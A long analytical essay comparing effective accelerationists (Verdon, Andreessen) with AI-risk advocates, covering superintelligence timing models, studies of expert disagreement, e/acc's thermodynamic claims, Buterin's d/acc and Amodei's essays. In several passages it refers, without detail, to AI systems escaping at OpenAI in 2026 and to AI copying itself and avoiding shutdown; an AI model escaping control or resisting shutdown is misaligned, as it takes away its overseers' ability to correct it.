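Suppose first that only people alive today count, that the risk is 10%, and that the wait is ten years. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence would have saved them all, researchers would have to use the ten years to cut the risk by at least 7.3 percentage points, to 2.7% or less, to make up for the deaths. If the wait lasted much more than 13 years, even removing the whole risk would not make up for them.

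*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could, assuming that everyone who might ever live counts equally. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about ten trillion stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost with every second of delay. Even so, Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the lives that extinction would. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

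Dividing one percent by ten million years gives a c of one billionth per year. The wait is then worthwhile if it removes just nine billionths of the total probability.

| Who counts | Share of value lost per year (c) | Risk that ten years must remove (d) | Risk left, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0.75% | 7.3 percentage points | 2.7% |
| Everyone who might ever live | 0.0000001% | 0.0000009 percentage points | 9.9999991% |

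Cosmic values alone are therefore a reason for caution. An accelerationist who wants conscious life to fill the galaxies, as Verdon does, must also believe that waiting would remove almost no risk. Even a risk "near zero" can justify waiting. If the risk were one in a million and ten years of research removed a tenth of it, that reduction would be ten times what is needed to justify the delay.

A better argument for such an accelerationist is that waiting creates its own risks, because a less careful country might take the lead or a temporary pause might never end. If a pause had even a 1% chance of becoming permanent, waiting would have to reduce risk by about 0.9 percentage points to make up for it. But this argument is about how governments behave, and someone who places no value on settling space could also make it.

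Nobody knows the true values of p and d. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the problem to a die with a star on one face and possibly on three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between one in six and four in six. Someone equally unsure about AI might not know whether ten years of research would cut the risk by seven percentage points or not at all. If only living people count, this uncertainty leaves open whether to wait, but if everyone who might ever live counts, even a small chance of a noticeable reduction justifies waiting, unless waiting brings its own dangers.

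### Bostrom's case for building sooner

Bostrom noted in 2003 that someone with a "person-affecting" view, who cares about the people who exist and not about creating more of them, should put more weight on speed, because today's people have to survive long enough to benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he adopts that view throughout and examines its implications in detail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since old age and disease will kill us all. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation.

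His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on those extra centuries. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the threshold would fall to about 33%.

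Bostrom then lets people choose when to launch. If safety research makes steady progress, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and progress is slow. The best delay is shorter when progress is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and usually also when progress is very slow, because waiting gains little. Bostrom also points out that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once, and allowing for this caution makes the best delay longer.

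Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before putting it to full use. Bostrom expects researchers to learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. This plan would not satisfy someone who wants no pause, or someone who thinks an AGI might escape during testing. The escapes at OpenAI in 2026 make the worry about escape hard to ignore.

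The launch date that best serves a person's own interests also varies. It is earlier for the old and the sick, who have less time to wait, and for the poor, who have less to lose, than for people who are young and comfortable.

Accelerationists could quote much of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, but he has not joined them. When the paper appeared online, he added a note that he had set aside the risk to future generations and that other important factors would affect the best date. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. Readers can easily miss these qualifications. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, covered the paper under a headline that ended "so we should go for it", though the line below it mentioned slowing down at the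 very end.

Effective altruists had made similar calculations before. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that accepting a risk of a few percent could be "a rational gamble for humanity", and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### Whether the camps differ only on valence

Two people can agree that the risk of existential catastrophe is 10% and still disagree about whether to wait, because one counts only the living and the other counts future generations, or because one trusts governments to run a pause and the other does not. The claim that the camps "differ only on valence", on whether superintelligence will turn out well, leaves out these disagreements. The LessWrong author wolajacy accepts a moderate existential risk and wants to build anyway. Someone else might put the risk at 1% and want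 to wait, because a 1% chance of killing everyone is still enormous if future generations count.

The phrase also makes the disagreement sound like a difference of temperament. Most risk advocates expect a bad outcome because of their views on how machines acquire goals, whether machines will seek power and how quickly researchers can learn to control them, all of which evidence can inform.

### What studies of the disagreement have found

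Three studies have examined why informed people disagree about AI risk. None recruited accelerationists as a group, so they test the critics' claim only indirectly.

In *Why They Disagree* (2026, first released in December 2025), Koçak, Puranam and Truong analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between April 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort the premises into facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones. In 82% of the 9,182 pairs, one person could not consistently hold both conclusions.

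The researchers also looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled everything else. About 40% of these concerned causes and 26% forecasts, while only 19% concerned current facts and 11% values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AI systems will block harmful ones, much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks a self-modifying AI would have to remain perfectly safe forever, because humanity would get no second chance.

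The method can detect disputes about values, which made up about a third of the disagreements Koçak and colleagues found when guests discussed AI companions. But the study was designed to find disagreements, so it cannot rule out a shared ideology. If both sides wanted the same posthuman future, they would disagree little about it, so Torres would expect this result. The optimists are also a mixed group. Their most common argument was that nobody has a credible path to superintelligence in the near future, which a typical accelerationist would deny.

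Field found two clusters of belief among the AI experts in the 2025 survey. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future AI would have no goals of its own, that people could always switch it off, and that AGI should come sooner. People in the other cluster saw AI as an agent that might escape control, and they tended to want more caution. Asked to rate the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, those who wanted AGI soon gave it an average of 3.4 on a five-point scale, while those who never wanted AGI built gave it 1.8. Views about speed were therefore linked to views about how AI behaves, as we would expect if the camps disagree about power-seeking and control.

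Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and those who knew it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the link was weak (a correlation of −0.23) and may run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Reading a short passage on AI risk barely changed participants' opinions. The sample may also be skewed, because about 90% of the people Field contacted did not respond, and most of the safety researchers who did came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Still, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of those who saw AI as a tool did not dismiss the subject.

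In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports how little their views changed. By the end, the typical worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, down from 25%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%, up from 0.10%.

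The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, and both saw a chance of about 90% that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. They defined this as AI that is better than humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about what would happen next. The worried group expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, and the sceptics expected this in 2450. So people can accept that powerful AI is coming and still doubt that it will transform the world quickly.

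The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more. One of the most useful questions Rosenberg and colleagues identified was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The escapes of 2026 come close to the kind of evidence the sceptics wanted. But the researchers expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

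An earlier, larger tournament ended the same way. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, moved neither the specialists nor the superforecasters very much. The short-term record does not show which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

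## How effective accelerationism defined itself against effective altruism

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) began on Twitter in May 2022, when an account called Beff Jezos announced it. Several people replied to ask what e/acc was. In *Tech Strikes Back*, her history of these events in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova described the name as a jab at effective altruism (EA). Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly post. Timnit Gebru called e/acc's founders "absolutely bonkers".

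Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, ran the account. He stayed anonymous until Forbes identified him, partly by comparing recordings of his voice. In an interview soon after the OpenAI crisis of November 2023 (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), he said he had watched pessimism about technology spread online and wanted to build an optimistic movement that would spread the same way. Two other pseudonymous accounts helped start e/acc. Swarthy wrote the first post on it, and Bayeslord wrote the manifesto with Verdon.

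In 2023, people with money and influence took up the label, including Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official. Some new supporters added "e/acc" to their online names.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Free energy is energy that can do work, such as sunlight or the chemical energy in food. Living things use it to maintain and copy themselves, and give off heat, which raises the entropy (roughly, the disorder) of their surroundings. Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, base their whole philosophy on this process. They borrow the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", in which matter arranges itself to capture more energy from its environment. They conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. In their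 view, evolution is a special case of this tendency, because things that copy themselves use up energy faster.

Intelligence continues the process on a shorter timescale, since an animal that notices patterns will find more food. Consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough. People then form "meta-organisms" such as companies and states, which compete for resources. Capitalism directs those resources to the ones most useful to civilisation, so Verdon and Bayeslord regard it as a form of intelligence.

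Their politics follows from this. They think society is too chaotic for anyone to steer from the top. Officials work from crude models and poor information, and one corrupt person high in a hierarchy can damage everything below. Even total surveillance would not help, since no human could understand an accurate model of the whole. In their view, competition does better because it tries many things at once. They support this with the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness.

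To illustrate the theorem, suppose half of a population leaves one descendant each and the other half leaves three, for an average of two. If the descendants take after their parents, three-quarters of the next generation will be of the more fertile type, and the average will rise to 2.5. If everyone had left two descendants, the average would have stayed at two. Verdon and Bayeslord infer that a society should allow as much variety as it can, and that heavy regulation of AI slows progress by making everyone do the same thing.

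E/acc aims to follow what its proponents call the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation capture energy on an ever larger scale. They have "no particular allegiance" to biological bodies. Most free energy lies far from Earth, and they think consciousness will have to move into machines to reach it. They add that humans would never have existed if earlier species had been afraid of evolving into something else.

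### Where the reasoning fails

The physics does not show that the universe favours such futures. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cites a "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", a name that runs together several related results. The closest to what the argument needs is the physicist Gavin Crooks's fluctuation theorem. It compares the probability that a process produces a certain amount of entropy, σ, with the probability that the reversed process uses up the same amount:

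P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^σ

When σ is 10, in units of Boltzmann's constant, the forward process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse, which is where the word "exponentially" comes from. But the theorem compares a process with its own reversal, not one future with another. The fact that a burnt log will not turn back into wood does not mean that every log will catch fire. England went further and argued that some systems drift towards states that absorb more energy. Whether a system does so also depends on which states it can easily reach, and the argument is far from showing that companies and artificial minds behave this way.

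In the LessWrong discussion *What's the deal with Effective Accelerationism (e/acc)*, a commenter who uses thermodynamics at work saw no connection between the second law and a mission to speed up technology. They suggested that e/acc drop the physics and argue instead that technology can end scarcity.

Even if the physics were right, it would give people no reason to feel safe. A superintelligence that killed everyone and covered the Earth with solar panels would capture far more free energy than humanity does now. Fisher's theorem gives no reason to feel safe either, because fitness there means only success in leaving descendants, and a deadly virus can be very fit in that sense.

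Competition also works only if people can survive its failures. Verdon compares a decentralised society to a quantum computer, which spreads its information over many parts so that damage to one part does not destroy it. That is a good argument against letting a few people control AI. But such error correction relies on faults being local and mostly independent. It can break down when many parts fail together, which is the kind of failure that people who warn about AI risk fear from a superintelligence.

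The argument also moves from "is" to "ought". Even if the universe tends towards greater use of energy, people need a further reason to help it along. A reader replied to the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her body should decay and feed younger living things. When Fridman raised a similar doubt, Verdon answered that people can disbelieve in gravity but cannot choose whether to obey it. That is true, but people can still avoid falling, and they can use their understanding of gravity to build aeroplanes.

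Verdon's better reply is that a civilisation must "grow or die". This gives people a reason to want growth, but that reason is civilisation's survival, which effective altruists also want. The question is then whether building AI as fast as possible makes survival more likely, which nobody can work out from thermodynamics.

The *Notes* also tells readers not to worry about intelligent "zombies", machines that think but feel nothing, because conscious minds will outcompete them. Verdon and Bayeslord give no mechanism for this. The evolution of conscious animals shows only that consciousness came with one way of making intelligence, out of cells. Intelligence made another way might not need consciousness, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. Even if conscious minds do win, they may not be happy, since pain can be as useful to an animal as pleasure.

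### The two movements compared

Mother Jones called e/acc a "repudiation" of effective altruism. Verdon was milder when Fridman asked him about EA. He approved of people trying to do good from first principles, and said that both movements want humanity to flourish and grow. He said they disagree over which "loss function" to use, a machine learning term for the quantity a system is trained to minimize.

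The table sets Verdon's version of e/acc beside the views of effective altruists who work on AI risk. Members of both movements vary.

| Question | Effective altruism | Effective accelerationism |
|---|---|---|
| What should people maximise? | The good of all who can feel, which many measure by happiness and suffering | The energy that civilisation captures and uses |
| Who should decide? | People who weigh the evidence, often through charities and governments | Buyers, investors and competing companies |
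| How should people treat the risk from AI? | Estimate it, and reduce it before building | Distrust the estimates, and let customers reject unsafe products |
| What should the state do? | Oversee the most dangerous work, or stop it | Stay separate from the AI companies |
| Must humans survive? | Yes, though some hope for posthuman descendants | They probably will, by merging with machines, but they have no special claim |
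| Does consciousness matter? | Yes, and an AI might lack it | Yes, and intelligence will bring it |

Verdon objects to maximising happiness because people can satisfy the measure without achieving anything. Someone might scroll through TikTok forever, or devote a career to reducing the pain of farmed shrimp, which he considers unproductive. Many effective altruists would reply that if shrimp suffer in enormous numbers, reducing their pain is very productive. He prefers energy as a measure because it is objective and, he thinks, hard to game, though a country could game it by heating empty buildings.

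Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion explained the mistake in the risk advocates' own terms. People notice that things they like, such as wealth and knowledge, tend to come with greater energy use. They adopt energy use as a convenient measure, forget that it was only a measure, and end up pursuing it while sacrificing the things they liked. AI researchers worry that a machine might go wrong in this way during training. The commenter suspected that a committed accelerationist would reverse this account and say that entropy was the universe's original goal and that love and friendship are humanity's deviation from it.

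The interview shows less disagreement on policy than the slogans suggest. Fridman read out four proposals from a paper by Bengio, Hinton and others. Verdon agreed that companies should be liable for what their AI does, and expected independent auditors to appear because customers would want them. He called it arbitrary to make companies spend a third of their research budgets on safety. He mainly feared an alliance between the government and the largest companies, which he thought could give a few people absolute power over everyone else. Bayeslord, too, has called alignment work valuable, under the name "reliability engineering".

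The two movements differ more on whether markets can make AI helpful. Verdon argued that customers will breed helpful AI much as people bred wolves into dogs. Fridman put to him AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Breeding works while the breeder chooses which animals reproduce, and Hendrycks worries about what happens when people no longer make that choice.

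Verdon would not give Fridman a probability that AI will kill most people, although Torres has quoted him putting the danger at "zero or near zero". Verdon said the future is too chaotic to calculate because small uncertainties grow exponentially. But he also said the laws of physics make a better and grander future statistically likely. If chaos rules out a forecast of doom, it should also rule out his optimistic forecast.

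Two of Verdon's other answers separate him from most transhumanists. He told Fridman that he was "for death", because a king who never died would stop society from adapting. He did, however, want people to live longer. He also doubted that AI would suddenly far surpass humans once it matched them. His work applying AI to physics led him to think that learning to control matter takes many slow and costly experiments. So the founder of e/acc rejected the fast intelligence explosion that Yudkowsky predicts, which is part of the forecast that the two camps supposedly share.

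### What e/acc inherited, mocked and reversed

The name e/acc is a parody, and so is much of the movement's style. Verdon said that supporters talk about thermodynamics as their god, and that jokes helped the movement grow because it is hard to argue with a cartoon frog. Still, a participant in *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought that most supporters were earnest and saw themselves as the good guys.

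Other similarities are inherited, and Torres has good reason to treat them as family resemblances. Transhumanists wanted to settle space and move minds into machines long before 2022, and Verdon named his company Extropic, which recalls the Extropians. He talks about ethics in the vocabulary of machine learning and probability, as many rationalists do. He told Fridman that people should scale up civilisation out of responsibility to the future humans it could support, which is very close to a longtermist argument.

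Verdon chose e/acc's politics at least partly for contrast. He told Fridman that the best balance between central control and freedom is always in the middle, and that e/acc pushes hard in one direction because the opposite view was taking over Silicon Valley. If nobody were working on AI safety, he said, he would probably argue for it himself. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed an alternative called d/acc, which Verdon described as an attempt at a middle ground. Some of e/acc's extremism is therefore a bargaining position. Its distrust of central control is more fundamental, since Verdon and Bayeslord had already set out the reasons for it in July 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared.

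That date also counts against a less flattering explanation. A comment in *What is up with e/acc*, another LessWrong discussion, held that most supporters began as right-wing opponents of "woke" politics and took the opposite of whatever view the other side held on AI. This may describe some people who joined later. But the founders had a worked-out doctrine early on, and Asparouhova reported an informal Twitter poll in which supporters split about evenly between left and right.

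### The debt to Nick Land

The word "accelerationism" predates e/acc and has nothing to do with effective altruism. The critic Benjamin Noys coined it for a tendency he opposed, and in e-flux (2025) he looked back on the "brief age of manifestos" that followed. Accelerationism's best-known thinker is Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capitalism as an intelligence that was assembling itself and would leave humanity behind. Verdon and Bayeslord credit him in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is intelligent. Their phrase "technocapital singularity" also appears in his 1990s essay "Meltdown".

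Verdon took the word "hyperstition", which means a belief that helps to make itself true, from the same circle. He uses the idea to explain why acceleration needs a movement if the universe already favours it. He argues that optimism makes a good future more likely and that talk of doom makes a bad one more likely. Expectations can work this way in a bank run, which happens because people expect it. But thinking about a disaster can also help prevent it, as engineers who study how bridges collapse tend to build safer ones.

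Unlike e/acc, Land did not promise that any of this would be good for people. *The no-human future* (2026), an essay about Land, contrasts the "tech bros" who use accelerationism as a weapon with the much darker thing he glimpsed. Xenogothic, a blogger from the older accelerationist scene, dismissed e/acc in *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as "rubbish", a rebranding of free-market optimism for the age of AI.

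### Andreessen's manifesto

Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, blames regulation for holding back human ingenuity. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* noted that the manifesto names Beff Jezos as a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. Bayeslord and Land are on the same list. Andreessen insists that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people. These ideas include existential risk, sustainability, the precautionary principle, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management.

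Andreessen borrows Land's picture of technology and markets as a single machine, but says that the machine serves people and may be the most "pro-human" thing there is. The *Notes* cannot be called pro-human, because it compares putting humans at the centre of intelligence to putting the Earth at the centre of the heavens. Someone who put "e/acc" on a profile after reading Andreessen might have wanted cheaper energy and fewer rules without ever having thought about replacing biological life.

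Andreessen's most serious charge is that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that letting those people die is "a form of murder". This is close to the argument that inspired effective altruism, made by the philosopher Peter Singer in 1972, that people who could prevent deaths at little sacrifice to themselves, and do not, are doing something seriously wrong. Effective altruists apply this principle to malaria nets. When Andreessen applies it to AI, he counts only the deaths that AI would prevent, but anyone who takes the principle seriously also has to count the deaths that AI might cause.

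### The label in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 few people still called themselves e/acc. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, an essay on LessWrong, put the movement's peak in the summer of 2024 and declared it mostly dead. It argued that the label appealed to people while believing in AI set them apart, and lost its appeal once AI became an ordinary tool that many associated with lost jobs and mediocre products. A commenter thought e/acc had faded because it won, having tied itself to Donald Trump's movement and got the unregulated technology industry it wanted. Both accounts rest on impressions, and the second overstates the victory if 404 Media was right to call Trump a "decel president".

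Verdon has carried on, in a somewhat more conciliatory way. In April 2026 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) posted his debate with Buterin, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* Later that year he went to a conference in Berkeley, where the rationalist community is centered, and recorded an interview for the podcast Manifold. He said that e/acc had been the antithesis to Silicon Valley's fear of AI and that it was time for a synthesis. He hoped that he and the "doomers" would challenge each other.

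His values had not moved much closer to theirs. He told the podcast's host, the physicist Steve Hsu, that suffering is not objective from the standpoint of physics, and that capturing free energy is a much better measure of progress. He wanted a morality in which it does not matter what a mind is made of, and was interested in aligning human culture with the survival of machines as well as the other way round. He also accused Anthropic, which he regarded as a product of EA, of being obsessed with building a single dominant AI.

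People still fight over the name "effective altruism", but no longer over "e/acc". Mathur (2026) reported in *P(doom)* that on September 16, 2026, an X account linked to the US Department of War posted a picture of Trump with a raised fist and the caption "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country."

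## Risk advocates who favour every technology except advanced AI

Many people whom accelerationists call "decels" want technology to advance faster in almost every field except AI. In 2023 somebody asked on Twitter whether there was an "e/acc for everything but nukes, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance". Rob Bensinger, who works for MIRI, replied that "the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer'". Torres quoted the exchange in Truthdig as evidence that the two camps are closely related.

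The person who asked wanted to rule out using AI in war and surveillance. Bensinger's colleagues want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, whatever its use. Emmett Shear drew the line more precisely when he called himself e/acc about everything except attempts to build human-level AI. He also described himself as a techno-optimist who thinks such an AI might be "catastrophically dangerous".

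Others still present themselves as supporters of technology. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) wrote that he came to his worries about AI "reluctantly". He had become a technology journalist because he was sure that the data centres of the early 2000s would matter to civilisation. In the 2026 podcast episode *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)*, Shapira put the chance of catastrophe at one in two but still claimed to be a techno-optimist in the short term.

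### What they would speed up

Risk advocates mention nuclear power and medicine most often. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on what AI could achieve, Amodei blamed regulation or misplaced fear for limiting the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. He thought bureaucracy slows clinical trials. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he argued two might have been enough. He also hoped people would live to 150.

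Vitalik Buterin has similarly complained that the American drug regulator is far too willing to delay treatments, and that bioethicists notice the people who die in an experiment but not the far larger number who die waiting for a cure. He wants to end ageing and supports engineering people to be more intelligent. Most of these views would fit in Andreessen's writing. These are the opinions of a few prominent people, though, and do not show how common such views are among risk advocates.

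### Why AI might deserve an exception

Danger alone does not make a technology an exception. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but hardly anyone wants to ban them, because engineers can study the crashes and build safer cars. Buterin says that in much of the history of technology, one version causes a problem and the next fixes it. He adds that the fixes were never automatic. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it, and solar panels became cheap after decades of deliberate effort.

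This method works only if people survive the first version. Buterin thinks that even a terrible pandemic or nuclear war would leave islands of civilisation to rebuild from, but that a hostile superintelligence might hunt down the survivors, perhaps even on Mars. The case for an exception is that a few technologies could fail once and leave nobody to correct the mistake.

The good record of past inventions is only limited evidence against the risk from advanced AI. No invention has wiped out humanity, but if one had, nobody would be around to record it.

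Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, objects to the exception for a different reason. He finds it hard to name a technology that society clearly regulates too little, and sees no strong reason to expect AI to be different. Campaigning for more rules would then push society further past the right amount of regulation. *The Technology Bucket Error*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, partly answers this by arguing that we can't predict what AI will do from a general belief that technology is good or bad. But Barnett's point is about how governments behave, and they might overreact even to a real danger.

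Anyone who thinks governments stifled nuclear power has to explain why the same governments would handle AI better. Amodei answers that the rules should be few, simple and cheap to follow. He also concedes that Anthropic has often found its own voluntary safety rules too rigid, because requirements that seemed important in advance turned out to be silly.

### Choosing which technologies come first

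In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", a policy of trying to slow the technologies that increase existential risk and speed up those that reduce it. He later argued that if science continues, people will eventually acquire almost every important capability that is possible. If so, they may have little say over which technologies arrive, but they can still influence the order.

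Suppose that a technique for designing deadly viruses will arrive in five years and a reliable defence in ten, and that each year between the two carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. The risk over those five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If extra funding brings the defence forward by three years, the gap shrinks to two years and the risk falls to about 4%. Delaying the technique by three years would reduce the risk just as much, but people would also wait longer for any medicines it made possible, and somebody would have to enforce the delay.

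Speeding up the defence is usually the easier policy to win support for, but it only works if a defence is possible. If no human defence could stop a hostile superintelligence, people would have to solve alignment first or delay the superintelligence.

The policy can also favour AI. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that a superintelligence could protect people from other dangerous inventions, which is a reason to want it before those inventions arrive.

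### Buterin's d/acc

Buterin developed this idea into a philosophy called d/acc in November 2023, a month after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" can mean defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the podcast 80,000 Hours, he argued that places that are easy to defend tend to be freer. Mountains protected Switzerland, while people on the open Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. He wants inventors to make the whole world easier to defend, as Switzerland is.

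| Threat | What Buterin would speed up |
|---|---|
| Armies and broken supply lines | Satellite internet, local solar power and food production |
| Diseases | Cleaner indoor air, early detection, faster vaccines |
| Hacking and theft, where everyone agrees who the attacker is | Secure chips, cryptography |
| Scams and misinformation, where people may disagree | Prediction markets, and Community Notes, the system that lets users of X correct each other's posts |

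Most of this list would be worth having even if AI posed no special danger, which helps explain why both camps found the essay reasonable. But measures such as cleaner air would not stop a superintelligence, and Buterin admitted he still had to deal with this "elephant in the room".

Buterin was unhappy with the two usual answers, one of which is to let a single international body build superintelligence carefully. He ran nine small polls across three online platforms, asking whether people would rather see one group monopolise advanced AI or see everyone wait ten years for it. Whichever group he named, most voters preferred to wait.

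Verdon favours the other answer, which is to have many competing AIs keep each other in check. Buterin doubted that this balance would last. The Ethereum network is safer when its members run several different programs, but at one point more than 70% of them relied on the same one. It took deliberate work to bring that share below 45%. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead too quickly for anyone to restore the balance.

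He preferred that people merge with AI, first through devices that connect brains to computers and perhaps later by uploading their minds. This is good evidence for Torres's view, since he tried to reconcile the two camps and ended up favouring a transhumanist future.

Buterin (2025) returned to the subject in *d/acc*, beginning with reasons to be careful about new regulation. He then offered two strategies. The first was to make people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he would support a global "soft pause" button, which few accelerationists would recognise as a kind of acceleration. According to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, chips in the most powerful computers would need new signatures every week from several international bodies. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's computing capacity by 90–99% for a year or two.

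Buterin still looks for ways to protect people without relying on a powerful authority. In *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (May 2026), Buterin, Dew and Pande discussed "sanctuary technology", which would keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

### Amodei on the promise and the danger

Amodei has written one long essay on the benefits of advanced AI and another on its risks. Both begin by describing what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works ten to a hundred times as fast as a person.

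In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei denied being a "doomer" and said that he talks about risks because they stand between us and a very good future. He estimated that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and many of these discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei guessed that enough clever researchers would make such discoveries ten times as often, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He doubted that they could fit a century into one year, because cells take time to grow and many experiments need the results of earlier ones.

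In the second essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if 50 million such geniuses suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. They might have hostile aims of their own, help terrorists, or let a dictator or a company seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might put huge numbers of people out of work. He also sees dangers in some of the advances he hoped for in the first essay. For example, rapid progress in biology might let people raise their own intelligence, but could also make them less stable or hungrier for power.

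Amodei does not think disaster is inevitable. He thinks the usual argument for doom wrongly assumes that an AI will pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. This is only partly reassuring, since one of those characters might be paranoid or violent, or might decide that it is playing a video game where the aim is to defeat everyone else.

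Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Those remedies set Amodei apart from Bensinger. Amodei rejects computer scientist Bill Joy's 2000 proposal that humanity give up whole fields of dangerous technology. He also calls it "fundamentally untenable" to stop AI or even slow it substantially, because authoritarian countries would carry on. In his view, democracies could deny those countries advanced chips and use the few years gained to build AI more carefully.

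Amodei agrees with Bensinger that AI is unusually dangerous, but he does not want to do without it, since he expects most of the progress he hopes for to come from AI. Yet by September 2026 he was asking the whole industry to slow down. The January essay had said that stronger evidence of danger might justify much stronger action, and the escapes that summer may have been that evidence.

### Shared faith or opposed programmes

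In his interview with Buterin, Wiblin said that everyone in the debate wants all the useful technologies eventually, and that they disagree only about whether the order matters. Buterin recalled that in 2020 the people who would later join e/acc and the effective altruists were "totally on the same team".

But Buterin also explained that the disagreement might be much deeper, because a pause would probably need something like a global government to enforce it. People who dislike other technologies would then try to use that power, perhaps to ban the genetic enhancement he supports. A permanent tyranny would also be a mistake nobody could correct, so the argument for making AI an exception can also be an argument against the pause. People's views may therefore depend on whether they fear rogue AI or all-powerful governments more. Wiblin worries most about rogue AI, with AI-enabled totalitarianism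 not far behind.

The exception is also much larger than it sounds, because accelerationists expect advanced AI to produce most other inventions. If Amodei is right about AI's effect on biology, combining faster drug approval with a twenty-year wait for advanced AI would probably delay more cures than the faster approvals could deliver.

Shear and Torres both think the two camps are close, but for different reasons. Torres thinks they want the same future and disagree about the danger. In Segan's interview *Emmett Shear on AI's culture wars*, Shear said that effective altruists and the original e/acc supporters are "mostly the same people" because both think a self-improving AI might destroy humanity, and that they differ over whether this would be bad. His description fits the early e/acc website, with its lack of affinity for biological humans, better than it fits Verdon, who puts the danger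 near zero.

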